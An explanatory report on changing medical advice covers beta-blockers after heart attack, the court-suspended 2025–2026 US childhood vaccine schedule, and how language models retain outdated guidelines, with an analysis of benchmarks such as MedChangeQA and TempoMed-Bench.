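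ABYSS (2024) tested stopping beta-blockers in 3,698 French patients with an ejection fraction of at least 40%, typically about three years after their heart attack. It was a noninferiority trial, in which investigators set in advance how much worse stopping could acceptably be, then checked whether the data ruled out a larger difference. ACC's *ABYSS* (2024) reports that 23.8% of patients who stopped died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized for a heart or circulation problem, against 21.1% of those who continued. The hazard ratio was 1.16 (1.01 to 1.33), and the trial did not show that stopping was noninferior.

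The extra events were mostly hospital admissions. Patients and doctors knew who had stopped, and a commentator quoted by MDedge pointed out that this can affect decisions about admission. A doctor may be quicker to admit a patient with palpitations who has just come off a heart drug. But a rebound in blood pressure could also make admission necessary. Stopping didn't make patients feel better either. ACC's *To Continue or Not Continue* (2024) reports that scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire changed by almost exactly the same amount in both groups.

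A South Korean trial, SMART-DECISION, came to a different conclusion. *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reports on 2,540 stable patients who had taken a beta-blocker for at least a year. Of those who stopped, 58 died, had another heart attack or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 74 of those who continued. The hazard ratio was 0.80 (0.57 to 1.13), well within the non-inferiority margin of 1.4. That margin was generous, though, because stopping could have raised the true risk by up to 40% and still counted as no worse than continuing.

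In August 2026 researchers presented a pooled analysis of the two trials. For the broad outcome that includes hospital admissions, the hazard ratio for stopping beta-blockers was 1.09 (0.97 to 1.24), with the upper limit just inside the margin of 1.25. For death, heart attack or admission for heart failure, it was 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23). A stable patient can probably stop without much added risk of dying or having another heart attack, but should do so with a doctor who can watch for a rebound.

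### The guidelines and their dates

The current American guideline, the *2025 Acute Coronary Syndromes Management Guideline* (Rao, 2025), recommends an oral beta-blocker within 24 hours for all heart attack patients who have no reason to avoid one, whatever their ejection fraction. The recommendation has the highest grades, class 1 and level A. The guideline committee wrote that REDUCE-AMI had "raised questions" about long-term use, but said the matter was still under study. A 2023 American guideline, which covers the years after a heart attack, suggests reviewing the need for the drug after one year if the ejection fraction is at least 50% and the patient has no other reason to take it.

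The table lists each guideline with the trials already published when the guideline appeared. CAPITAL-RCT, from 2018, preceded all the guidelines but was too small to be conclusive.

| Guideline | Ejection fraction 50% or more, no other reason for the drug | Ejection fraction 40 to 49% | Large recent trials already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| European, heart attack (2023) | Leans in favour (class IIa, level B) | Leans in favour above 40% (class IIa, level B) | None |
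| American, chronic coronary disease (2023) | Review after one year (class 2b) | Not covered by the one-year review | None |
| American, heart attack (2025) | Start within 24 hours (class 1, level A) | The same | REDUCE-AMI, ABYSS |
| Australian, heart attack (2025) | Consider withholding if an artery has been reopened and other treatment is optimal | Recommended if pumping is impaired | REDUCE-AMI, ABYSS |
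| European, heart failure (2026) | No new recommendation | Recommended (class I) | All those above |

American and Australian committees gave different advice in the same year, possibly because the Americans were mainly addressing the first day in hospital and the Australians long-term treatment. The limbic's *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* quotes the Australian wording.

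Guideline committees also have to stop reviewing new evidence at some point. Michelle O'Donoghue, who helped write the American guideline, said in ConsultantLive's *Gray Areas and Controversies in the 2025 ACS Guidelines* that more beta-blocker trials had come out after the committee finalised its text.

The European Society of Cardiology's 2026 heart failure guideline was the first of these to appear after the pooled analyses. Its new recommendations include a beta-blocker for people who have heart damage and an ejection fraction below 50% but no symptoms of heart failure yet (Guideline Central, 2026). The society also dropped the "mildly reduced" category and now classes any ejection fraction below 50% as reduced.

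The favourable result, from 1,885 patients, was included in the heart failure guideline within a year. The main American and European advice on heart attacks has not yet changed in response to the unfavourable result, from 17,801 patients. The difference is probably due to scheduling, since the heart failure guideline was due for revision and mostly concerns weakened hearts. At the society's congress in August 2026, a speaker from Madrid argued for ending the practice in patients whose hearts pump normally, in a talk titled *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients*.

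### Following the guideline or the evidence

The pooled analysis of patients with normal ejection fraction came out on 9 November 2025. By early December 2026, the American recommendation had conflicted with the best evidence for almost 13 months. REDUCE-AMI, the first sign of conflict, is more than two years old.

In *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, Jernberg (2026) argues that the guidelines should change for patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or above and no other reason to take the drug. Jernberg helped lead both REDUCE-AMI and the pooled analysis, so he is defending his own work, but the results support him. Deaths were about equal, with 335 among patients on beta-blockers and 326 among the others, and no subgroup clearly benefited. Patients who don't benefit from the drug still risk tiredness, dizziness and a slow heartbeat.

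The American recommendation's level A grade is also less reassuring than it looks, because it reflects the number and design of the trials but not whether their patients received anything like modern treatment.

There are still sensible reasons to follow the guideline. The recent trials enrolled most patients after the first day, so they hardly tested the early start that the American committee recommends. An older trial of more than 45,000 patients tested treatment in the first 24 hours and found 18% lower odds of another heart attack but a 30% higher risk of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. The American committee therefore excludes patients at risk of shock and advises a low starting dose.

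The trials may also have missed a modest benefit. Between 11% and 18% of patients switched to the other group's treatment within the first year, which makes any real difference look smaller. Jernberg replies that analyses limited to patients who kept to their assigned treatment gave similar results. In the first 12 months, 235 patients on beta-blockers and 271 without them had one of the three events, a hazard ratio of 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05). That could be a real early benefit, but more patients died of heart disease on beta-blockers (97) than without them (78), and both differences could easily be due to chance.

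The trials also excluded many patients. In BETAMI-DANBLOCK, about half of the people screened were ineligible despite an ejection fraction above 40%, mostly because they already needed a beta-blocker for an irregular heartbeat, uncontrolled blood pressure or heart failure. The evidence therefore doesn't support withholding the drug from everyone with a normal ejection fraction.

The evidence deserves more weight than the guideline on long-term treatment of patients like those in the trials, because the committee had not seen most of that evidence. The guideline is still the better source on treatment during the first day in hospital.

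### Two patients

Researchers who built a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of medical reversals for language models cite this change as an example. But "Should I take a beta-blocker after my heart attack?" has no single right answer unless the question gives the ejection fraction.

Take two 60-year-olds who are leaving hospital after a first heart attack. Doctors have reopened the blocked artery in both. Neither has heart failure, chest pain, a rhythm disorder, high blood pressure or a reason to avoid beta-blockers. The first has an ejection fraction of 55%, and a correct answer in December 2026 would be:

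> You probably don't need a beta-blocker long term. In trials with almost 18,000 patients like you, about 8% died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure over three to four years, whether or not they took one. The American guideline still recommends starting the drug, and the European one favours it less strongly, but both came out before most of these trials. Your cardiologist may have a reason to prescribe it for now. If so, you can ask when you will review it together, and it's best not to stop suddenly on your own.

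The second has an ejection fraction of 45%:

> Yes, I recommend taking a beta-blocker. In trials, patients with an ejection fraction of 40 to 49% had about a quarter fewer deaths, heart attacks and cases of heart failure if they took one. This group had fewer than 1,900 patients, so the benefit could be much smaller or larger. American and European guidelines both support treatment. You'll probably take it for several years, and it's best to talk to your cardiologist before stopping.

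The 50% line comes from how investigators grouped their patients, and Cosentino and colleagues caution against treating it as a biological threshold. Doctors usually estimate ejection fraction by ultrasound, and two readings of the same heart can differ by several points. A patient whose reading is 49% one month and 51% the next may have moved from the second answer to the first even though the heart hasn't changed.

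## The US childhood vaccine schedule in 2025 and 2026

Federal officials changed the US childhood vaccine schedule on little new evidence, whereas official advice on beta-blockers has been slow to follow a change in the evidence. A judge then suspended most of the vaccine changes. The newest official documents are therefore not the ones in force, and major medical societies reject them.

### How the schedule normally changes

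The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes a schedule of the vaccines it recommends for children. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts founded in 1964, reviews the evidence and votes on recommendations, which the CDC then adopts or rejects. States decide which vaccines children need for school, but private insurers and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, must by law cover what the committee recommends.

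A "routine" recommendation means that doctors vaccinate by default unless a child has a medical reason to avoid the vaccine. Under "shared clinical decision-making" there is no default, and the doctor and parents decide for each child. Most of the dispute is about moving vaccines from routine to shared decision-making.

### A new committee and a new schedule

Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, recounted the events in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In May 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered the CDC to stop recommending the COVID-19 vaccine for healthy children and pregnant women. He did not consult the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 of its members, and two days later he began appointing replacements.

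On 19 August the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule. Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" the same day and warned doctors that the law does not shield them from liability for recommendations that depart from the CDC's list.

Until December 2025, a first dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth was routine. The virus damages the liver and can pass from an infected mother to her baby during delivery. That month the new committee voted 8 to 3 that, if the mother had tested negative, parents should decide individually whether their baby gets the birth dose. The CDC announced the vote on 5 December, the same day President Trump told the health department to compare the American schedule with those of other rich countries.

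On 5 January 2026, the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11. CIDRAP's *HHS announces unprecedented overhaul of US childhood vaccine schedule* reports that the change took effect immediately and that officials had modelled it on Denmark's schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*, federal officials developed the new schedule alone, without involving even the committee that Kennedy had appointed.

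### The ruling, and what is in force

The academy and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and every vote the new committee had taken. He found the government had probably broken the law in two ways. Congress has written the committee into several statutes, so the CDC could not change the schedule without it. The law also requires advisory committees to have a fair balance of members, and by Murphy's count at most six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. His preliminary ruling holds while the case continues.

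The hepatitis B dose at birth is routine again because Murphy suspended the votes as well as the January schedule. If he had suspended only the schedule, the December advice would have come back. Legis1, citing a July report by the Congressional Research Service, describes the schedules now in force as mostly the versions from January 2025.

The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. The *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) says that the schedule from before 5 January "continues regardless of this appeal". *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 6 October, some appeals judges had doubts about the suspension. The chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The committee had not met since the March ruling. A government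 victory would let the committee vote again, but would not revive the January schedule or the earlier votes.

On 10 August 2026 Trump tried again with an executive order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). It repeats the January list of 11 diseases against which all children should be vaccinated, and calls for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine into three shots once separate products are available. According to AJMC's *Trump Childhood Vaccine Order* (2026), the order does not immediately replace the CDC's schedule, and a commentary in Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) notes that it has no statutory force. The order gave a task force of federal officials until 8 November to present plans, which might include changes to the schedule. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood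 Vaccine Recommendations* warns that this could bypass both the CDC and its committee.

The order advises states to reconsider their school requirements, but they can refuse, and many oppose the changes. In the *Brief of Amici Curiae States of Arizona* (2026), fourteen states and the governor of Pennsylvania supported Murphy's ruling. A coalition of states is also suing in California, where a federal judge has let the case proceed, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

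### The health department's reasons

The department's case is in Høeg and Kulldorff (2026), *Assessment of the U.S. Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule*. Tracy Beth Høeg is a senior official at the Food and Drug Administration, and Martin Kulldorff works for the health department and briefly served on Kennedy's new committee. They argue that the United States is an outlier among similar countries, that the public has lost trust in vaccine advice, and that nobody has studied the safety of the whole schedule well enough.

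One assessment compared the American schedule with those of 20 other rich countries. In 2024 the United States recommended 84 to 88 vaccine doses against 17 diseases for every child, while Denmark recommended 30 doses against 10 diseases. One MMR shot counts as three doses in these counts. Yearly flu and COVID-19 shots make up roughly 35 of the American doses.

Høeg and Kulldorff propose keeping a vaccine on the list for all children if similar countries agree on it, and they add the chickenpox vaccine because stopping it could cause problems. But some of the vaccines they removed are also widely recommended. By their count, only two of the 20 countries do not recommend the hepatitis B vaccine at all, and only three do not recommend the vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. Fifteen recommend a meningococcal vaccine for all children.

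Høeg and Kulldorff cite a fall in Americans' trust in health care from 71.5% to 40.1% between 2020 and 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of children vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella fell from 95.2% to 92.7%. They think a shorter list with less pressure would persuade more parents to accept the most important vaccines. That is possible, and the Danish authorities have used a similar argument. But they also report that American vaccination rates were high and stable in the decade before the pandemic, when the schedule was already long. They blame the loss of trust mainly on pandemic policies, and it is unclear why a shorter schedule would restore it.

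On safety, they want large placebo-controlled trials, such as ones that give some children a vaccine earlier and others later. They also want studies that compare the long-term health of vaccinated and unvaccinated children. They say all the vaccines should meanwhile remain free to any family that wants them.

### The critics' reasons

Critics object to both the process and the evidence. Céline Gounder, a doctor and journalist, wrote in *HHS Overhaul Marks Major Shift in U.S. Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) that no new safety concern or scientific finding had prompted the January changes. The American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* quotes Sindhu Srinivas, of the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine, who welcomed the ruling for stopping changes that were not based on evidence. The American Academy of Family Physicians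 wrote in a notice to members that experts had thoroughly reviewed every vaccine on the earlier schedule for safety and effectiveness.

Critics also dispute the comparison with other countries. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *HHS Announces Changes to Recommended Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026) cites an analysis of 38 countries by the news site STAT, in which the shortened American schedule was itself an outlier, comparable only to Denmark's. This is consistent with Høeg and Kulldorff's count, because the United States went from recommending more vaccines than any similar country to recommending about as few as the country with the shortest list.

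KFF looked at the plan to split the MMR vaccine into separate shots and found no evidence for Trump's claim that separate shots are safer. It notes that outbreaks increased when countries such as Japan stopped using the combined vaccine.

Murphy weighed the risk to public health when considering whether to suspend the changes, though he did not have to decide who was right about the medicine. He found the medical groups' evidence more convincing and remarked that the government had barely tried to rebut it. The government's lawyers replied that they wanted more children to get the most important vaccines, and that both sides "believe in vaccines".

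### What new evidence was there?

In the other cases, the advice changed after new evidence of harm or lack of benefit. That evidence came from large randomised trials for heart rhythm drugs and tight blood sugar control, and from case-control studies for putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

Høeg and Kulldorff offer much less evidence. In the main study of long-term harm they cite, from 2023, CDC researchers found that children who had received more aluminium, which some vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response, were more likely to develop persistent asthma. The hazard ratio was 1.19 for each milligram (95% interval 1.14 to 1.25), which amounts to double the risk at the average exposure. This would be a serious harm if the aluminium caused it.

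But the study was observational. Families who keep up with vaccinations may also see doctors more often, so their children may be more likely to be diagnosed with asthma. The same kind of bias misled researchers about hormones and heart disease. The finding also cannot explain which vaccines the department downgraded. The department kept the vaccines against whooping cough, pneumococcal disease and human papillomavirus (HPV) on the list for all children, although they contain aluminium, and removed those against rotavirus and flu, which contain none.

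The evidence that the benefit is small is mostly that the diseases are rare. Hepatitis A, for example, kills about one American in 10 million a year, so even a rare side effect could outweigh the benefit of vaccinating a typical child. That is a fair point, although a disease may be rare partly because people are vaccinated against it. Høeg and Kulldorff report that American deaths from rotavirus fell from 3.3 to 1.6 a year after the current vaccines came in, and call this a very small decrease. Deaths are a poor measure of this vaccine because its main benefit in a rich country is keeping children out of hospital, and Høeg and Kulldorff give no figures for that.

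One of their proposals does resemble an ordinary revision. They recommend one dose of HPV vaccine instead of two because studies have found that one works as well or nearly as well, and five of the 20 countries had already made the change.

Much of the rest of their argument is that good safety trials are missing. That is a reason to run trials, but it is not evidence of harm. Officials here changed the advice and called for the trials to follow, whereas in CAST the advice changed after the trial.

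### Does a healthy newborn need the hepatitis B vaccine?

Babies need the hepatitis B vaccine at birth if their mother has the virus or her status is unknown, and Høeg and Kulldorff agree with this. The disagreement is about babies whose mothers have tested negative. The table lists each body's recommendation for them.

| Source | Date | Answer if the mother tested negative | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
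| CDC, earlier schedule | Mostly January 2025 | Yes, starting at birth | In force again since 16 March 2026 |
| Advisory committee | December 2025 | Parents decide individually | Suspended |
| CDC, revised schedule | 5 January 2026 | Only for high-risk groups, or if doctor and parents choose it | Suspended |
| American Academy of Pediatrics | 2026 | Yes, as in the earlier federal schedule | The academy's current advice |
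| White House | 10 August 2026 | The same as the revised CDC schedule | Federal policy, but does not replace the CDC schedule |

The academy's 2026 schedule covers 18 diseases, including hepatitis B, according to the medical website epocrates. AAFP says the academy endorses the committee's earlier schedule.

Høeg and Kulldorff have a reasonable argument about the timing of the first hepatitis B dose. Of the 20 countries they compare, only Australia and Portugal recommend it at birth for babies whose mothers tested negative. If the test is reliable and nobody else in the household is infected, waiting probably adds little risk. But a mother can catch the virus after her test, hospitals can mix up results, and babies infected at birth usually carry the virus for life. Giving every newborn a dose helps protect babies in these cases. Countries that wait may be better at testing every mother and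 following up every baby, and Høeg and Kulldorff acknowledge that health systems differ.

The January schedule went further than their argument supports by ending the routine recommendation at every age. Most of the 20 countries recommend the vaccine at some point in childhood. Their passage on hepatitis B also cites no new evidence that the vaccine harms babies or fails to protect them.

A good answer to a parent in December 2026 would therefore be yes, with the first dose at birth. It should add that the White House wants to leave the choice to parents and doctors, and that many other rich countries start later when the mother has tested negative. Insurance covers the vaccine either way.

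### Newest is not the same as in force

A language model told to prefer the latest federal document would choose the August executive order. If told to prefer the latest CDC schedule, it would choose the one from January 2026. Either way, it would be wrong about which schedule is in force, because the court reinstated an older schedule that later documents had replaced.

To get this right, the model needs Murphy's order as well as the schedules. A search for advice about newborns could easily miss the order, because it is a 45-page legal ruling mostly about how agencies make decisions. Murphy suspended the committee's votes as well as the January schedule, and if the model doesn't account for both, it might give the December advice on hepatitis B.

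Knowing which schedule is in force does not settle which advice is medically best. If Kennedy had appointed a balanced committee and it had voted for the same changes, the new schedule might well be in force today, with no more evidence behind it. At a hearing, Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, and the government's lawyer said no. If the courts accepted that view, the CDC's newest schedule would always be in force, however weak the evidence for it.

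## What language models remember of changed advice

When a chatbot answers questions about sleeping positions or beta-blockers without searching, the answers come from its weights, which reflect decades of old and new advice. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the strongest models usually picked the current recommendation when the old one was among the options. They were much worse at identifying which advice applied in a given year.

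### Why old advice is so common in training text

A recommendation from 1990 has had 36 years to spread through textbooks, lecture notes, leaflets and websites, while one from 2025 has had a year or so. Most copies of the old advice carry no warning that it has changed. The 2001 abstract in favour of tight blood sugar control reads as it did before the NICE-SUGAR trial, many web pages have no date, and guideline committees sometimes drop a recommendation without comment.

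Researchers also keep defending claims that trials have refuted. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007), in *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, examined articles citing two observational studies from 1993, in which people who took vitamin E had about 40% less heart disease. In 2000 a large randomised trial called HOPE found no benefit. The share of citing articles that favoured vitamin E fell from 77% in 1997 to 57% in 2001 and 50% in 2005. By then a meta-analysis had linked high doses to more deaths.

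The number of favourable articles fell faster than their share, because people cited the 1993 studies less and less. Tatsioni and colleagues sampled every third citing article from 1997, every second one from 2001 and all of them from 2005. Scaling up their counts gives about 123 favourable articles in 1997, 64 in 2001 and 28 in 2005, and roughly 3, 16 and 19 unfavourable ones. But a model learns from the old articles as well as the new ones, and over these three years favourable articles outnumber unfavourable ones by almost six to one.

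This sample exaggerates the support for vitamin E, since people who cite a study often agree with it. Of 29 articles from 2005 that cited HOPE, six favoured vitamin E. Many articles that favoured it didn't cite HOPE at all. In the 2001 and 2005 samples, 50 of the 68 articles that left out HOPE were favourable, compared with 10 of the 44 that cited it. The same happened with beta-carotene, which researchers once thought prevented cancer. A decade after trials had refuted this, 10 of 16 articles citing the original claim still supported it, and none of the ten cited the main trial against it. A model trained on such an article is exposed to the old claim without the correction.

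Few developers publish their training text, but the text behind the open model OLMo is public. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, searched it for the titles of systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in them. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often, which fits the idea that old findings have had longer to spread. This evidence is indirect, because Cochrane often keeps the same title when it updates a review, so a title does not show which version a passage describes. A passage may also mention an old review to correct it.

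Fresh web data does not fully solve the problem, because a recent copy of the web contains many old pages. *Dated Data* (2024) measures this by comparing how well a model predicts successive versions of the same documents. For many models, the best-predicted version came from a date quite different from the official training cutoff. The researchers traced the mismatch partly to web collections whose contents did not match their dates, and partly to difficulty removing duplicates.

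### A toy example

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 passages that begin "In intensive care, keep blood sugar between". In 900 of them the next words are "80 and 110", the old target, and in 100 they are "140 and 180". The model gives the old target a probability p and the new one 1 − p. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −900 × ln(p) − 100 × ln(1 − p)

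The loss is smallest where 900/p = 100/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. A model that picks its words at random according to these probabilities will give the old target nine times out of ten. If it always picks the most likely words, as many tests require, it will give the old target every time.

Real models differ from this one in several ways:

- **Selection of training data.** Developers remove duplicates and favour sources they trust. If the 900 old passages are copies of 150 texts and the 100 new ones are copies of 50, removing the duplicates lowers p from 0.9 to 0.75.
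- **Context.** The probabilities depend on everything in the question. If 50 of the passages mention NICE-SUGAR and 45 of those give the new target, a question that mentions the trial will mostly get the new target.
- **Later training.** Developers go on to train models to give answers that people rate as good. This can make a model prefer the new target even if the old one is far more common in the text.

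Passages that mention old advice may also warn against it, as most recent writing about CAST does. Counting such passages therefore gives a reason to expect outdated answers, but measuring how often models give them requires testing the models.

### Questions whose answer changed

Vladika and colleagues built such a test from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. They used a language model to turn each review into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. They called the resulting set of 16,501 questions MedRevQA. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them (33%). These 512 make up MedChangeQA, and two annotators checked all its labels by hand.

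One question in the set is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wanted larger and better studies, so the verdict was "not enough information". By 2019 they had concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly, and the verdict became "supported". This kind of change, from too little evidence to a clear verdict, was the most common in the set and is quite different from a guideline reversal.

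Eight models answered the 512 questions without any documents to consult. The table shows how often each model gave the outdated verdict, and its F1 scores against the old and the new verdicts. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model assigns each verdict to more of the questions that have it and fewer that don't. The last two rows are calculations from the number of questions with each verdict.

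| Model | Gave the outdated verdict | F1, old verdicts | F1, new verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |
| Random choice | 33.3% | about 33 | about 33 |
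| Always "not enough information" | 46.3% | 21.1 | 15.9 |

The results do not support Vladika and colleagues' conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. Random guessing would produce the outdated verdict a third of the time, and with 512 questions, chance could easily move that figure to between 29% and 37%. Five models gave outdated verdicts at rates within this range. Llama and OLMo matched the new verdicts better than the old ones, and across all eight models the average F1 was less than half a point lower for the new verdicts.

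GPT-4o, Mistral and DeepSeek gave the outdated verdict more often than chance would explain. They may have been reproducing old advice from their training data, or they may just answer "not enough information" often. That was the old verdict for 237 questions and is the new one for only 160, so a model that often gives that answer will look outdated.

Judging by the F1 scores, a simpler explanation for most of the results is that the models could hardly answer these questions. They did somewhat better on the full set of 16,501 questions, scoring between 36.5 and 45.7.

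The models' explanations give better evidence of old knowledge. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that wrong answers most often went with references to outdated research, such as reviews many years old. On the full set, average scores were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the models' training cutoffs were all in 2023. Limited coverage of recent findings in the training data could explain this, but so could harder questions in recent reviews.

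### Choosing between the old and the new guideline

A test of outdated knowledge needs other wrong answers to compare with the old advice. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) included such answers in TempoMed-Bench, described in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected 23,195 papers that looked like guidelines and used a language model to link those by the same organisation on the same topic, which gave 3,411 series. They then used the model to look for recommendations that had changed between versions, and another model to check them. This left 721 changes. They turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the current recommendation, the old one, two wrong options and "I don't know".

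Each question names the guideline and its year. One describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. The Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline does not class her as obese, because her BMI is below 25. The 2024 guideline does, because it also uses waist size.

The table gives results for six of the 14 models, in per cent. The unusable answers did not pick any of the options.

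| Model | Current | Old | Wrong options | "I don't know" | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.3 | 17.9 | 10.6 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 |

GPT-5 chose the old recommendation about five times as often as the two wrong options combined, so most of its mistakes were not random guesses. Small models chose both the old recommendation and the wrong options more often. GPT-4o mostly answered that it didn't know, which lowered its score. When it chose between the old and current recommendations, it chose the current one 86% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.

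These scores probably overstate what the models know about the guidelines. In a sample question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the current answer is the longest and most thorough option, while one wrong option is to drop human checks and formal risk analysis. A sensible reader could answer correctly without having seen either guideline. The old recommendation also has an advantage over the wrong options because experts once endorsed it.

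The links between guidelines are not fully reliable either. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, went through the 3,411 series again for their own benchmark. They warn that the later guideline in a linked pair is not always the direct successor of the earlier one, and they kept only 1,266 direct revisions. The 721 questions passed a further check that both recommendations concerned the same decision, so the problem may affect them less.

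There is less evidence on newer models. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, tested several of them on an older set of cancer questions whose answer key for the main type of lung cancer is now largely out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers matched the lung cancer key 85% of the time, GPT-5.4's 82% and Claude Opus 4.6's 51%. A high score may mean that a model has retained the old advice, but a model can also score low without having learned the new advice. Claude also scored lower than the other two on liver cancer (74%, against 91% and 89%), where the guideline had not changed.

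### A gradual decline

Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell gradually, roughly in a straight line, as the current guideline got more recent. If the training cutoff were the only problem, accuracy should have stayed high for guidelines from before that date and dropped sharply for later ones. They suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text because fewer people have cited them yet, which would explain why accuracy was already falling before the cutoff.

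Models sometimes follow guidelines published after their training cutoff, and the reasons are less obvious. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, looked at 20 cases in which GPT-4o followed a guideline published after the model's release. Some guidelines repeated older advice, such as a yearly flu vaccination for everyone from six months of age. Others recommended something that earlier papers had already proposed, or that any tactful adviser might do, such as gently encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help. In some cases the grading was too generous, and GPT-4o got credit for mentioning immunotherapy in general when the guideline recommended one particular drug.

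Repeated advice cannot explain the results on TempoMed-Bench, which includes only recommendations that changed. But guidelines usually lag behind the evidence, sometimes by years. A model trained in early 2026 could have learned from the pooled beta-blocker trials that patients whose hearts pump normally gain little from the drug, even though the main American guideline had not changed.

### The right advice for the wrong year

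A doctor reading a patient's records from 2005 may need the old advice to judge whether the treatment followed the guidelines of the time. To test whether language models can supply it, Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question so that the old recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for the current guideline, depending on the model.

GPT-5 got 38% of these historical questions right, compared with 80% of the current ones. (The 80% is higher than the 71% in the table, apparently because it leaves out unusable answers and "I don't know".) The year made some difference to GPT-5's answers, since it picked the old recommendation only about 17% of the time in the original questions. GPT-4.1 picked the old recommendation in 27% of the historical questions and 19% of the original ones, so the year hardly affected its answers. Search tools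 helped GPT-5 more than GPT-4.1 on the historical questions, but neither became reliable.

Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget historical advice during training. But the models may still have the old advice in their weights and have learned in later training to recommend what is right today, whatever year the question names. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A stricter test used guidelines with exactly two versions. The researchers asked whether the latest guideline in a given year supported the new recommendation, and then whether it supported the old one. They repeated both questions for every year from 2000 to 2026. If the advice changed in 2015, a model should accept only the old recommendation up to 2014 and only the new one from 2015. The published percentages correspond to 55 pairs of guidelines:

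| Pattern of answers | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched in the right year | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switched in the wrong year | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the new recommendation | 7 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Always the old recommendation | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Yes to everything | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 29 |
| No to everything | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
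| Irregular | 43 | 35 | 27 | 32 | 19 |

GPT-5 dated the change correctly for only two of the 55 pairs, but the test is very demanding. Each pair requires 54 answers, and a single mistake may be enough to make the pattern irregular. A model that got each answer right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 54 right for only about 6% of pairs.

The scoring is also flawed because it requires a model to accept the old recommendation for every year before the change, even years before the old guideline existed. A model that correctly answered "no" for those years would not match the expected pattern. GPT-5's irregular answers are still a bad sign, but its score of 2 out of 55 makes it look worse at identifying which advice applied in which year than it probably is.

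### How a model can know the advice but not its date

A model needs much less information to give today's advice than to say when that advice took effect. Suppose 500 passages in the training text give the current blood sugar target in intensive care, and ten of them mention that it replaced a lower target after a trial in 2009. The 500 passages are enough to answer a question about today's target. To answer a question about 2005, the model has to have learned about the change from those ten passages, connect it with the question, and work out that 2005 came before it. A recommendation's validity boundary is the date or event from which it no longer applies, which for the old target is roughly 2009. Most passages about either target do not mention this boundary.

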